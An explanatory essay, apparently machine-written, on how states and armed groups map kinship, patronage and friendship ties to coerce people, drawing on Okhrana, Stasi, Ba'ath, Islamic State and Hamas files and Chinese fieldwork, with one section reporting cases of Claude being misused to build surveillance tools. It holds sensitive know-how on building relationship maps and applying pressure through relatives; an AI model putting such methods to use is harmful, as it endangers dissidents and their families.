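# AI-assisted mapping of social relationships as a tool of coercive control

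## What a relationship map is and how it becomes a means of pressure

A relationship map is a record of people and the ties between them. Genealogists, epidemiologists and detectives make such maps for ordinary reasons. Governments and armed groups also make them to control people, because someone who ignores a threat to themselves may give way when the threat falls on a brother, or when the request comes from an uncle who pays their wages. Haji Bakr, a former Iraqi intelligence colonel, planned the takeover of northern Syria by the armed group Islamic State. According to Der Spiegel's *The Terror Strategist*, his handwritten papers instructed the men he recruited as village spies to list the powerful families, the leading members of each, and their sources of income. He also planned to have followers marry into the most influential families. Software, and lately artificial intelligence (AI),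 may change how many villages such a list can cover, how fast, and whether anyone in the village has to cooperate.

### Ties and influence

A kinship tie is a link by blood, marriage or adoption. Many states already record a large share of these ties in birth, marriage and household registers, so they are the easiest ties to look up.

A patronage tie links a person who gives jobs, money or protection with one who gives loyalty in return. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, a review of political science research on such exchanges, cites James Scott's 1972 definition: a person of higher standing uses influence and resources to protect or benefit someone of lower standing, who repays with support and personal service. Hicken finds four features in many definitions: the link joins two people, each side's help depends on the other's, the two are unequal, and they expect to deal with each other again.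 The patron has a hold over the client because the patron can withdraw help, such as a job, if the client gives nothing in return. Registers rarely show patronage. Hicken also notes that many clients have little or no contact with their patron, because a chain of brokers (local officials, landowners, respected business people) stands between them. A map of direct contacts can therefore miss the patron.

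Influence is one person's capacity to change what another does, whatever the formal link between them. *Elite Capture* (Mattingly 2016) argues from case studies of Chinese villages that strong lineage groups, temples and social clubs can empower local leaders, who may use informal influence to control their own group and enrich themselves. Influence has a direction and a strength, and it fades. A household register can show that two men are brothers but not that they last spoke ten years ago. A coercer wants to know who influences whom but usually has records only of ties, so relationship maps made for this purpose contain a good deal of guesswork.

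### Coercive control

The term "coercive control" comes from the study of domestic abuse. Evan Stark, who founded one of the first shelters for battered women in the United States, objected to measuring abuse by counting injuries. In *Coercive Control*, he describes a pattern in which men deny women their freedom by controlling their dress, food, work and social life, often with little violence. He likens it to hostage-taking and calls it a crime against liberty.

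From here on, coercive control means lasting control of whole populations through threats, surveillance and dependence. Much of Stark's account still applies. The harm lies in the continuing loss of freedom as well as in any single act, and surveillance does much to maintain control between threats. But unlike an abusive husband, a ministry or militia doesn't already know whom its targets love or who lends them money, and it uses a relationship map to find out.

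### Four uses of a tie

A coercer who knows that someone is connected to a target can use that person as an informant, punish them in the target's place, or send them to persuade the target. If that person is a patron, winning them over can also bring over their dependants.

Relatives and friends make good informers because they know things that strangers do not. Some volunteer, for money or out of a grudge, while others have no real choice. Adamson and Tsourapas (2020), in *At Home and Abroad*, retell the account of a Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands. In 2014 Chinese police got his phone number from his relatives in Xinjiang, made his brother call him, and then took over the call. They used the brothers' relationship to press him for information on other Uyghurs in the Netherlands, saying they would take his brother if he did not provide it.

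Proxy punishment is harming or threatening one person to control another. The sociologist Dana Moss, whose definition Adamson and Tsourapas cite, used the term more narrowly, for harassing, confining or injuring relatives at home to gather information about dissidents abroad and take revenge on them. Adamson and Tsourapas write that a government may use it to punish a past act, deter a future one or compel an act it wants. They count 29 Egyptian journalists, media workers and activists abroad whose families the government targeted between 2016 and 2019. They call the method low-cost because the government acts only on its own soil, does not violate another state's sovereignty and attracts little press coverage. The government must know who the relatives are, and Adamson and Tsourapas argue that governments can now identify these family ties quickly by monitoring social media accounts and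 private messages.

Persuasion is a quieter form of pressure. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2013) describes how local officials respond when a protest breaks out. They investigate the activists' social ties, find people who might help stop the protest, form them into a work team, and send them to talk relatives, friends and fellow townspeople into standing down. Deng and O'Brien call this relational repression. Team members who fail can lose their salary or their post, or face prosecution, so they are under pressure too. A later article by O'Brien and Deng, *Preventing Protest One Person at a Time*, notes that such persuaders often have only a loose connection to the police. They are relatives, friends or neighbours who work for the government or receive benefits from it, and their ties to both the protester and the state make them useful.

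Winning over a patron promises the most influence for the least effort. Using case studies, an experiment and a national dataset from rural China, Mattingly (2019) argues in *Co-optation* that local notables in government help the state control their own group. The state then finds it easier to requisition land and enforce family planning, and villagers do not gain a stronger voice. Hicken's review suggests that followers may go along because a patron can penalise a client in many ways, while a client acting alone can rarely make a patron keep a promise. Scholars disagree about how free clients are to leave, and a patron whose clients can leave may bring nobody with him. In the Syrian city of Raqqa, the chiefs of the 14 largest clans swore allegiance to Islamic State's leader in 2013, and Der Spiegel adds that chiefs of the same clans had sworn loyalty to President Bashar al-Assad only two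 years earlier. Oaths that change so quickly are weak evidence of what clan members will do.

An invented family of six illustrates the four uses. Tomas lives abroad and writes articles against his government. His sister Ana talks to him every Sunday, so officials press her to report what he says and whom he meets. His younger brother Pavel is a student at home, and the police detain him for a week after each article. Their cousin Marek works at the town hall, and his supervisor tells him to ring Tomas and persuade him to stop, or lose his job. Their uncle Josef owns a haulage firm. When the government offers him a road contract, he lets his employees know that they should not be seen with Tomas's friends. Lena, his niece by marriage, drives one of his lorries, so she stops visiting Ana. Officials needed only a family register, a call log and a payroll to identify Tomas's five relatives,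 who have written nothing. They could also be wrong. If the Pavel in the register is another man with the same surname, the police detain him anyway. Wrongly flagging a person or tie is called a false positive.

### Selective and indiscriminate coercion

Coercion is selective when it targets people for what they themselves did, and indiscriminate when it targets whole groups. The distinction comes from research on civil war, above all the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). Kalyvas calls violence selective when the attacker intends to establish individual guilt. Indiscriminate violence replaces individual guilt with guilt by association, whether with a nation, a region, a village or a family.

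By that standard, Pavel's detention is indiscriminate because he did nothing, even though the police picked him out precisely. For Tomas, it works more like a selective threat, since his own articles prompted it and it should end if he stops writing. An accurate relationship map lets the coercer harm an innocent person and still tie that harm to someone else's conduct. If the police detained Pavel whatever his brother did, Tomas would have no reason to keep quiet.

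That last point is the core of Kalyvas's argument. He starts from what he calls the identification problem, which is that fighters and spies hide among civilians. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to contact with insurgents. An army that cannot find its enemies may punish everyone near them. But then obeying the army doesn't keep people safe, and if a rival army can offer protection, they may decide that joining it is safer. Punishment deters people only if it depends on what they did, so the army has to know who did what.

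Neighbours have this knowledge, but outsiders must obtain it. Kalyvas writes that they can do so by collecting physical evidence such as photographs and captured documents, by using force or blackmail, or by receiving information that people give willingly. He considers the last method the most common and probably the most effective, especially when ordinary civilians denounce others. People denounce only where they feel safe, because the victim's family can retaliate by denouncing them to the other side. He therefore predicts the most selective violence where one side dominates without full control, and little where two sides are evenly matched. Informers also lie, often to settle private quarrels. No army can check every report, but Kalyvas argues that it does not have to, as long as people believe it chooses its victims carefully.

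Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture. Controlled comparisons were lacking, and a few detailed studies found that such violence had worked better than people generally thought. He also exempts cases where one side is far stronger. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* explains that armies use indiscriminate violence anyway because it takes far fewer resources than finding the right people. The theory also assumes a rival to whom people can turn. Kalyvas allows that random terror may work for a dictator, so his argument does not apply unchanged to a one-party state that faces no armed opponent. The difficulty of getting information remains, however, because a government that wants its citizens to believe that silence keeps them safe still has to tell the silent from the outspoken.

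Digital traces are the records that ordinary use of technology leaves behind, such as call logs, locations, posts, payments and contact lists. In 2006 Kalyvas rated physical evidence poorly because it took advanced technology to obtain, was hard to interpret, and was of limited value where control was in dispute. If digital traces reveal ties on their own, a coercer needs less cooperation from neighbours and no longer has to protect the people who provide it. But the traces replace only part of what a neighbour knows. A call log can show that Ana and Tomas speak on Sundays, but not what they say or whether she agrees with him.

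### Three jobs for AI

AI can extract relationships that people have stated in text, estimate relationships that no one has recorded, or write the software that joins one database to another. These uses fail in different ways, and a safeguard that works for one may not work for the others.

A language model can extract relationships from large numbers of messages. If a message mentions "my brother-in-law's shop", the model can enter both a kinship tie and a source of income in a table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator, aligned with the Chinese government, who used the company's model Claude to turn messages from more than 100 monitored WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into structured records in Chinese. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, was monitoring Uyghurs in Syria and singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. A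 model can misread a joke or a nickname, but anyone who keeps the original message can check the record against it.

Relationship inference estimates ties that were never recorded, so there is no document to check its results against. In the same publication, Anthropic describes a surveillance platform built for Mali's state intelligence service that includes a function for inferring clandestine meetings. If such a function relied on phones that are often close together at night, it would flag strangers in neighbouring flats as well as lovers and conspirators.

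In the third kind of work, the model may never process any citizens' data. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering for the Malian platform, which monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks and matches people against the biometric civil registry. Linking a phone record to a registry identifies the person behind the number, and possibly their family. Anthropic banned the account, which disrupted further design work but did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the client's own computers with locally installed AI models.

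### The line with lawful investigation

Detectives investigating a smuggling ring also chart who is married to whom and who pays whom, and they may use the same software. Four conditions separate their work from coercive control. They start from suspicion of a particular person. A court, or another body independent of the police, authorises the intrusive steps. The people affected can challenge what was done and obtain a remedy. Nobody is penalised for being someone's relative. If Josef's lorries carry contraband, the police can lawfully map his firm and question Lena about it, but they cannot detain Pavel to make Tomas come home.

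Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, and Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the platform to get around this requirement. At the operator's request, the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number no longer asked for a warrant by default, and it kept its records indefinitely. A software setting that no judge sees can thus determine whether a legal limit holds.

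Bulk collection strains the rule of individual suspicion because the state gathers everyone's records first and looks for suspects later. For years the US National Security Agency collected Americans' call records in bulk, and its analysts could trace calls up to three hops, or links, from a suspect's number. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme. Officials had argued that analysts searched the records only from numbers already under suspicion, but critics answered that the collection itself was the intrusion.

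The ban on penalties for relatives is not absolute in democracies either. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held, in *Department of Housing and Urban Development v. Rucker*, that public housing authorities could evict tenants for the drug offences of household members or guests, even if the tenants did not know about them. Prosecutors also routinely offer leniency to an accomplice who testifies against a friend. They can reply that the accomplice faces pressure only for his own crime. That does distinguish him from Pavel, but the difference is small when the charge is trivial and the prosecutor brought it to get the testimony.

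A government can meet the first condition on paper by widening its definition of a crime. China designates the Uyghur armed formations in Syria as terrorists, and many states would regard gathering intelligence on an armed group abroad as legitimate. Searching for members with family in Xinjiang is harder to defend on those terms, because the relatives are suspected of nothing and, as Anthropic points out, only China's domestic security services could make use of them.

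## Files left by secret police and armed groups

Secret police forces rarely explain their methods, but outsiders have obtained the files of several. Revolutions opened the files of the Okhrana, the political police of tsarist Russia, in 1917, and those of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, in 1989 and 1990. The fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003 exposed the records of Iraq's ruling Ba'ath Party. Syrian rebels took papers from Islamic State in early 2014, and Israeli officials say their forces seized files in Gaza from Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed the territory. Clerks, detectives and informants compiled nearly all of this material. It gives a rough idea of how much work a relationship map took, and how reliable it was, when people had to establish each tie in person.

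### How ties got onto paper

Victor Serge's *What everyone should know about repression* describes a chart made by the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police. It measured about three feet by two and was titled "Connections of Boris Savinkov". Serge was a revolutionary who reached Russia in 1919, read the captured police files and found some on himself. Savinkov had organised assassinations for the Socialist-Revolutionary Party. His name stood in a rectangle in the middle of the chart, with lines running to small coloured circles. Red circles marked 23 people from his "combat" work, green ones 37 direct contacts, political or otherwise, and yellow ones nine relatives. Brown circles marked people whom his friends and acquaintances knew. One line led to a woman named Barbara Varkhovskaya, and from her to twelve people in Petrograd and five in Kiev. These 17 people were two steps from Savinkov, who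 may never have heard of them.

Such charts drew on reports from detectives who followed people, informers inside the parties, the revolutionaries' own publications, and intercepted letters. The detectives earned 50 roubles a month. Their superiors usually kept the target's real name from them, so they recorded the person under a nickname, such as "the Housekeeper", and logged every visit the person made, to the minute. Specialists then compiled tables by hand of how often someone visited an address, how regularly and for how long. According to Serge, these tables sometimes showed a person's probable influence. But regular visits could also have an unrelated purpose, such as collecting rent.

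Copied letters put people in the files whom no detective had followed and who may have written nothing themselves. Clerks recorded even a passing mention of a name on a card, with a number that led back to the copied letter. Serge writes that three ordinary letters from different revolutionaries could give away a fourth if each happened to mention him.

In *Security Policing in Late Imperial Russia* (2005), Iain Lauchlan, a historian who worked in the police archives, describes how the police kept their files. Clerks registered Socialist Revolutionaries on red cards, Social Democrats on blue, anarchists on green, students on yellow and everyone else involved in politics on white. They also gave colours to houses in the major cities, and a single visit by a suspect was enough to put a house and its residents on record. Lauchlan also mentions charts, which he calls vast and spidery.

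The political theorist Hannah Arendt knew of these charts at second hand. She wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that only the size of the sheet limited them, and that one gigantic sheet could in theory show how an entire population was connected. In her view, the police had given up the old dream of reading people's minds for the dream of a map on the office wall that showed who was tied to whom, and how closely. She thought the new dream achievable. At the scale of Savinkov's chart, a sheet for the Russian Empire's 140 million people would have covered roughly a square kilometre. Gathering the information for the lines was a greater obstacle than paper, because each line required an afternoon of detective work, a copied letter or an informer's report.

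The Stasi drew similar charts, also by hand. In *How the Stasi Spied on Social Networks*, the journalist Julia Angwin published one that she obtained from the Stasi archive in Berlin. The undated chart has 46 connections, which link the target to people (an aunt), to a place (a church) and to contacts by post, by telephone and at a meeting in Hungary. One label refers to an "Operational Case Jentzsch", presumably Bernd Jentzsch, a poet who went over to the West in 1976. In the caption to its annotated translation, *Stasi Social Network Analysis*, ProPublica writes only that the chart "appears to show" the connections of a poet under surveillance. Angwin had help from Gary Bruce, a historian of the Stasi, but even a specialist has to guess at parts of a chart without the officer who drew it.

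Joseph Sassoon of Georgetown University told Stanford News, for *Ba’ath Party archives at the Hoover Institution reveal brutality*, that Iraq's Ba’ath Party had kept up "meticulous filing and cross-referencing" for more than thirty years, on people from high-school age to retirement. The party collected information on every aspect of the lives of applicants to military colleges and police academies. Like a line on a chart, a cross-reference lets an official who holds one person's file find the next.

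Haji Bakr's papers set out a plan for mapping places that his men did not yet control. He wanted to know about powerful families and their incomes, and about each village's imam, including the number and ages of his wives and children, whether he drew a salary, who paid it and who had appointed him. The answers about pay and appointment would show who the imam's patron was. Der Spiegel reports that the village spies also had to note anyone who was a criminal, was homosexual or was having a secret affair, so that the group could blackmail them later. Once Islamic State held territory, it also took the records of banks, land registries and money-changers, which showed who owned which houses, fields and sheep.

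The Hamas files that have become public describe people's conduct more than their family ties. *Secret Hamas files show how it spied on everyday Palestinians* (Rasgon and Bergman, 2024), published in *The New York Times*, describes seven intelligence files, dated from 2016 to 2023, and a 62-slide presentation. They came from the General Security Service, a secret police unit that was formally part of the Hamas party but worked like part of the government. The unit relied on informants, some of whom reported their own neighbours. It opened files on people who went to protests or criticised Hamas in public, and it sometimes followed people to find out whether they were having an affair.

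### Staff, informants and money

The Okhrana was too small to fill Arendt's sheet. Lauchlan estimates that it had a few thousand employees. Its Special Section, which analysed intelligence for the whole empire, had about 15 intelligence officers. The St Petersburg branch had 750 people at its height, including 220 who followed suspects and did miscellaneous duties, 70 who ran informers or analysed reports, and 200 informers. The Moscow branch was about half that size. The Okhrana's spending peaked at around five million roubles in 1914 and was usually less than a tenth of what Russia spent on its police.

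The Okhrana was much smaller than its reputation suggested. The archives of the tsarist police department opened only in the early 1990s, and Lauchlan (2002) argues in *Russian Hide-and-Seek* that they show much of what historians took for granted to be myth. Estimates of the number of informers are one example. Serge reported an index of more than 35,000 names and thought that between 35,000 and 40,000 people had served the police over twenty years. Early critics of the Okhrana believed that it employed up to 40,000 informers. The government that took over the archives in 1917 could find only 600, and recent surveys put the maximum at 2,000 at any one time.

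Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the number of people who ever served as informers with the number serving at one time. If 2,000 informers served at a time and each stayed for a year, there would be 40,000 names after twenty years. But some informers served for decades, and numbers were not always at their peak, so the larger total still looks too high.

Most revolutionaries also believed, wrongly, that the police had a secret letter-opening office in every city. A Soviet historian who searched the archives found seven before 1914, with 49 employees in all, and called reports of others "sheer hallucinations". The belief helped the police at no expense. Lauchlan notes that the mere rumour of watchers tended to unnerve conspirators, which fits Kalyvas's argument that whether people believe surveillance is accurate can matter as much as whether it is.

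East Germany, by contrast, tried to watch everyone. BStU, the agency that administered the Stasi's records after reunification, says the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff and an estimated 189,000 informants by 1988. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), historians had put the number of informants at 174,000 until research by Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it, nearly two decades after the files opened. He also estimated that 620,000 people worked undercover for the Stasi over the life of the state. In a country of 16 million, 189,000 informants comes to one for every 85 inhabitants, compared with one for every 70,000 under the Okhrana at its peak.

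| Organisation | Staff | Informants | People on file | Population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okhrana, 1900 to 1914 | a few thousand | at most 2,000 at a time | 55,000 on cards in 1900 | over 140 million | Lauchlan |
| Stasi, late 1980s | 91,015 | 189,000 | about a quarter of the population | 16 million | BStU, DW, Angwin |
| Hamas General Security Service, 2023 | 856 | not known | at least 10,000 | a little over 2 million | Rasgon and Bergman |

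Stasi surveillance did not necessarily yield much information. Angwin obtained a log on a forty-year-old man whom two agents followed in turn for nearly thirty hours in September 1979, including a night outside his flat. They learned that he had taken in his laundry, driven a child around within the speed limit and delivered some rolls of wallpaper. Another file, on a schoolboy whom the Stasi hoped to recruit, contained reports from his head teacher and his club. Angwin remarks that she has seen Facebook profiles with far more information. Three informants watched a third target, a man who wrote oppositional poetry, but the Stasi had not opened his mail or listened to his calls by the time the state collapsed.

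The Hamas unit was smaller than the Stasi relative to population. It had one employee for about every 2,500 residents of Gaza, while the Stasi had one for every 175 East Germans, and more than 160 of the unit's 856 people worked on propaganda and online attacks. Its monthly expenses before the war were $120,000, or about $140 per employee, so either the pay was very low or someone else covered part of it. Michael Milshtein, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told Rasgon and Bergman that the unit was just like the Stasi, and he may be right about the atmosphere. Mkhaimar Abusada, a political scientist from Gaza City, told them that many people censored themselves to avoid trouble.

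Haji Bakr expected to need even fewer people. His organisation opened missionary offices and picked one or two men from those who came to the lectures to spy on their own village. Most of the informants on his lists were in their early twenties, and some were 16 or 17. He did not need detectives because the informants already knew their village, but he had to find them first. Der Spiegel reports that Islamic State withdrew for a time from towns where resistance was too strong or supporters too few.

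### Errors in the record

An outsider can spot some mistakes in these files, and there are presumably many more that nobody can now detect. The files struck Serge as very accurate, especially about firmly established organisations, but he also found what he called amusing discrepancies in the best-prepared reports. Both can be true because the police could have minutes of every secret meeting when an informer sat on a party's committee, but knew much less about a friend of a friend. The people who copied intercepted letters abroad often did not know the language and made recognisable mistakes as a result.

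The Okhrana's managers distrusted their own reports and worried that officers were inventing informers, so an inspector interviewed the informers in person and compared the results. According to Lauchlan, officials also slanted intelligence to please powerful patrons, and some produced dubious reports about a threat from Russian Freemasons. Ignorance was another problem. The head of the gendarmes in Kiev around 1900 reportedly considered Pushkin's poetry subversive and had never heard of Lenin. A chart of social ties drawn up under such an official could record every tie correctly and still flag people who had only lent each other books.

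Officers can also record a real contact but misinterpret it. In August 2023 Hamas officers stopped Ehab Fasfous, a journalist in Gaza, on his way to a protest. They seized his phone, went through his recent calls, and wrote that he was in contact with "suspicious people" in Israel. Fasfous told Rasgon and Bergman that these were Palestinians who owned food and clothing companies, and that he helped run their social media accounts.

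The same reporters describe a December 2017 investigation in which Hamas officers followed up a tip that a woman was behaving immorally with the owner of a clothes shop. They recorded that she spent an hour in the shop one day and more than two hours the next. They offered no evidence of wrongdoing, but still proposed that "relevant parties" deal with the matter. Like the Okhrana's specialists a century earlier, they treated the length of a visit as a measure of a relationship, although a customer, a relative or an employee might have stayed as long.

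None of this evidence gives an error rate. To calculate one, a historian would need a sample of recorded ties and an independent way to check them, and the police had little reason to keep a list of people they had wrongly suspected. The Okhrana also never gave intercepted letters to the courts, because it wanted to hide that it opened mail, so defence lawyers could not dispute what officers had read into them.

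### What the officials did with the maps

The Okhrana used its charts mainly to plan arrests. One sheet, titled "Plan for the liquidation of the Social-Democratic organisation of Riga", set out 76 names in some 30 units. "Liquidation" meant arresting everyone at once, before anybody could warn the others or burn papers. The more sophisticated officers were reluctant to do this because, Lauchlan writes, they thought indiscriminate arrests only widened the opposition. Kalyvas later made a similar argument about civil wars. These officers preferred to leave a group in place and read its post. The Okhrana also monitored the private lives of Social Democratic Party members and their families to study quarrels within the party.

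The Stasi turned this interest in quarrels into a method called *Zersetzung*, which means decomposition or corrosion. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024), a text from the Brandenburg state commissioner for the legacy of the communist dictatorship, reports that East Germany was under closer observation from the West by the 1970s. The ruling party wanted to keep persecuting its opponents, but in ways that looked less conspicuous and less brutal. Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, therefore told officers to make more use of *Zersetzung* against political opponents. It defined the aim as provoking, exploiting and deepening disagreements among people whom the Stasi classed as hostile.

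Officers had to map a person's relationships before they could use *Zersetzung*. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive, a case under the directive usually began with a hint that someone had broken East German law. Officers then made enquiries about the person's family, friends and colleagues before drawing up a plan of measures, which might include *Zersetzung*. *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, a book about the informers and their exposure, describes *Zersetzung* as an essential part of every full-scale operation, whereas the archive presents it as one option. According to the book, informers made new contacts with the target or exploited existing ones.

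The measures were mostly psychological. In a German journal article, Nussmann and Guski-Leinwand classify *Zersetzung* as a personalised and concentrated form of repression in which the Stasi intervened in people's social and economic lives to destabilise them. Because officers worked covertly, victims could easily blame bad luck or themselves for losing a friend or a job.

*Zersetzung* is a fifth use of a relationship map, beyond the four in the previous section. The informer, the hostage, the persuader and the patron are useful to a coercer because their ties to the target hold, whereas *Zersetzung* breaks the tie. In the invented family, officials would not need Ana to report on Tomas if they could make Tomas believe that she did. That belief would end his relationship with his sister, though she had done nothing. *Zersetzung* also requires more than a chart of who knows whom, because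 an officer who wants to set two friends against each other has to know what they already disagree about.

According to the BStU, East Germany's Stasi did not generally keep records on children, but it often investigated the whole family when it suspected a minor of a politically motivated crime. It might also open a file on a minor when it was recruiting informants in a school.

Ba'athist Iraq punished relatives openly. Lisa Blaydes, a Stanford political scientist who studied the party archive for her book *State of Repression* (2018), told Stanford News that the regime often punished the families of people who had failed to support the party. It also rewarded the families of "martyrs", the party's word for men who died in the Gulf War of 1991, with promotions and places in education, while people with ties to political protesters were kept from advancing. Officials could apply this pressure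 without making a threat. They would check the file when someone applied to a police academy, and a father who knew this might try to keep his son away from a demonstration. The archive documents the rule and the filing behind it, but not how many fathers acted that way.

Islamic State's plans went further into private life. Haji Bakr wanted his followers to marry into leading families so that the group would have a source inside each household "without their knowledge". Files that the group left behind in Aleppo contain the same policy, along with a list of 34 fighters who wanted wives, several of whom also asked for furniture. The list shows that the housing office was involved in the policy, but not whom the fighters married or whether any bride's family told them anything.

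In their report on Fasfous, Hamas officers recommended "closing in on him" and defaming him, among other measures. He told the reporters that while the officers had his phone, they used it to send flirtatious messages to a colleague to frame him for a moral offence. If his account is true, they used his relationship with a colleague against him, much as a Stasi officer might have done with a forged letter.

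### How the files survived and what is missing

Each of these archives reached readers through people with their own purposes. Serge wrote to instruct fellow revolutionaries and to persuade them that the enemy was formidable but had been bound to lose. The Okhrana's Paris office, which watched exiles, left a separate set of papers. According to Fischer, Basil Maklakov, the last tsarist ambassador to France, sealed them after the revolution of March 1917, reopened them for a committee that hoped to prosecute police officials, and sealed them again when the Bolsheviks took power.

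Stasi officers began destroying files as soon as the state started to crumble. Citizens occupied the office in Erfurt on 4 December 1989 and the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. They saved most of what remained, but a great deal had already been destroyed, including many of the foreign espionage department's records. Under German law, people who apply to see their files receive them with the details of third parties blacked out. This protects neighbours and relatives, but it also hides much of what a relationship map consists of. A reader of the chart that Angwin published can count 46 links but cannot look up the people at the other end to find out what became of them.

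The Hoover Institution in California holds the Ba'ath Party's files, which run to more than ten million digitised pages. The Iraq Memory Foundation, a private group, collected them and handed over the first batch in 2008. Because the pages can identify people, researchers sign an agreement before seeing them. American war-crimes investigators have also looked at the collection, since records of coercion can help convict the people who kept them.

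Haji Bakr's papers were found by accident. In January 2014 a neighbour in the Syrian town of Tal Rifaat pointed him out to local rebels. They went to his house, he opened fire, and they killed him before they knew who he was. A man who feared Islamic State's death squads hid the papers under boxes and blankets. He let a single page go to Turkey that April, and Der Spiegel saw the rest in November. Someone could have removed or added a sheet in those ten months, but Haji Bakr had written much of the material in ballpoint on notepaper from the Syrian defence ministry's department for accommodation and furniture, a mundane detail that counts against a forgery.

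The Aleppo files, which run to hundreds of pages, came from another rebel group, the al-Tawhid Brigade. After long negotiations, the brigade released everything except a list of Islamic State spies in its own ranks.

Der Spiegel tested the plan against months of its own interviews in Syria and concluded that the group had carried it out meticulously. *The ISIS Emni*, an article in *Perspectives on Terrorism* about the group's intelligence service, relies mainly on first-person accounts from defectors. It supports the broader claim that former Iraqi intelligence officers built the organisation as a state with a secret service at its core. The article is only a partial check, because it sets out to extend the magazine's findings and because defectors have their own reasons for describing an organisation that left them little choice. The spying itself is better documented than the use of family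 ties. In Raqqa the first people to disappear were the head of the city council, then the brother of a well-known novelist, then a man who had led the painting of a revolutionary flag on the city walls. Der Spiegel does not say whether the brother was targeted because of the novelist or because of something he did himself, and Islamic State denied such kidnappings at the time.

Selection bias is a greater concern for the Hamas files than for the others, because Israel's military intelligence directorate supplied them during the war. The directorate also provided the figure of at least 10,000 Palestinians on file. Rasgon and Bergman spoke to people named in the papers, who confirmed biographical details and recounted the same events. A Palestinian with inside knowledge confirmed that the service existed and was one of three security bodies. This is good evidence that the seven files are genuine,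 but they may not be typical. If each of the 10,000 people had one file, the reporters saw fewer than one file in a thousand, and the directorate chose which ones to pass on.

Details that officials chose to leave out are harder to recover. The report on Fasfous does not mention the flirtatious messages, and his own account is the only evidence for them. The Hamas files refer to censorship, intimidation and surveillance rather than physical violence, but a clerk who leaves out a forged message could also leave out violence. Other officials wrote more frankly. One Islamic State document lists pretexts the group could use to seize the largest flour mill in northern Syria, such as embezzlement and ungodly conduct among the workers. A reader who found only the public accusation would have misunderstood the motive.

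Files are most useful when they contain a superior's complaints. In the mid-1990s, Saddam Hussein ordered that deserters should lose an ear. Blaydes found a document that counted the deserters caught in different parts of the country and the number whose ears doctors had removed, and a follow-up memo in which a superior complained that the doctors were not cutting off enough. A historian who had only the order would have assumed that the doctors obeyed it. People may have quietly refused to carry out a directive on *Zersetzung* or a plan for arranged marriages in the same way, and nobody would know unless someone had complained in writing.

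It is hard to tell from opened archives whether the maps kept people in line, because most archives open when a government falls. The Okhrana decimated several revolutionary groups but could not save the tsar, and the Stasi's 91,015 employees did not save East Germany. Because the opened files come mostly from governments that lost power, they are weak evidence that such surveillance fails. The files of governments still in power remain closed, apart from leaks such as the Karakax list of detainees and their relatives in Xinjiang. Even for East Germany, where the files are open, the best evidence of how informants affected trust and earnings comes from economists who compared districts with many informants to districts with few.

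## Interviews and fieldwork on pressure through relatives and friends

Files rarely record what happens when an official's cousin visits a protester, so researchers have interviewed hundreds of the people involved. The most detailed study of officials at work concerns a protest against polluting factories in Dongyang county, in the eastern Chinese province of Zhejiang. From April to July 2007, two years after the protest, Yanhua Deng interviewed 122 people, including protest leaders, officials at several levels and ordinary villagers. She used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee introduces the researcher to others. She also collected work diaries, meeting records and an internal daily report, which let her check people's memories.

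### From a list of names to a visit

*Relational Repression in China*, which Deng wrote with Kevin O'Brien, breaks relational repression into four steps, starting with the search for ties. In Dongyang, officials made one list of protesters and another of people the government could call on, such as teachers, pensioners and retired town officials, then searched for connections between the two. They recorded, for example, that a deputy chief at a reservoir was the son-in-law of a protester's uncle, and that a teacher's mother was active in the protest camp. They kept searching until the protest ended, because kinship ties took time to discover and people came and went.

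Officials then form the work team, and their first choice is government employees with relatives in the protest. In the third step, each team member takes responsibility for a particular protester. In the village at the centre of the Dongyang protest, 48 team members had 50 protesters to persuade, and in another village 36 members had 22. Members without a close tie to their protester had to find someone who had one. Deng and O'Brien think this indirect approach is less likely to succeed, because the pressure weakens with every intermediary. A chart may therefore show a tie through an intermediary as usable when it is nearly useless in practice.

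The last step is to punish persuaders who fail. In Dongyang, a deputy chief of the investment bureau lost his duties because his aunt would not leave the camp. In 2004, the government suspended more than 160 public employees without pay in Jiahe county, Hunan, when their relatives resisted the demolition of their homes.

Much of the persuasion comes from these punishments. In Gongyi county, Henan, a carpet-factory worker knelt in front of her grandmother, who was refusing to give up her house, and begged her to sign, saying, "Otherwise they won't let me go back to work." The grandmother signed in tears. Officials needed to threaten only the granddaughter, who both delivered their demand and would be punished if her grandmother refused it.

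### Why it largely failed in Dongyang

Farmers from eight villages around the town of Huashui had complained for four years that a chemical park was ruining their crops and their health. On 24 March 2005, residents of the worst-affected village pitched a tent at the park's entrance to stop deliveries. Officials and police tore down tents there four times before county leaders formed a work team on 30 March to persuade the protesters to leave. Over the next ten days the team reportedly held 135 meetings and made more than 4,000 home visits, but the camp grew. At about three in the morning on 10 April, the county sent in more than 1,500 officials and police. The fighting injured over 100 of them and more than 200 villagers. Afterwards the camp had about 30 tents, from 22 villages. The county went back to persuasion for more than a month, with about 200 people on the team. Villagers let officials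 remove the tents on 20 May, several days after the county had promised to close all 13 factories.

The protesters had prepared for pressure through relatives. Ten villagers had spent between one and three years in prison after a clash at the park in 2001. The 2005 organisers therefore recruited as many tent-sitters as they could who had no close relatives working for the state, which left officials few strong ties to find.

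Deng and O'Brien report that most team members also had little to fear, because officials seldom punished anyone for failing to persuade a person who was not a close relative. Team members knew this, expected to fail, and made little effort. One villager came across several groups of them sitting in a pavilion. They explained that their superiors would criticise them if they stayed in the office and the villagers would abuse them if they went to the tents, so they planned to chat there until the end of the working day. Others stood near the camp for a few minutes and counted that as a visit. These accounts cast doubt on the local newspaper's figure of 4,000 home visits.

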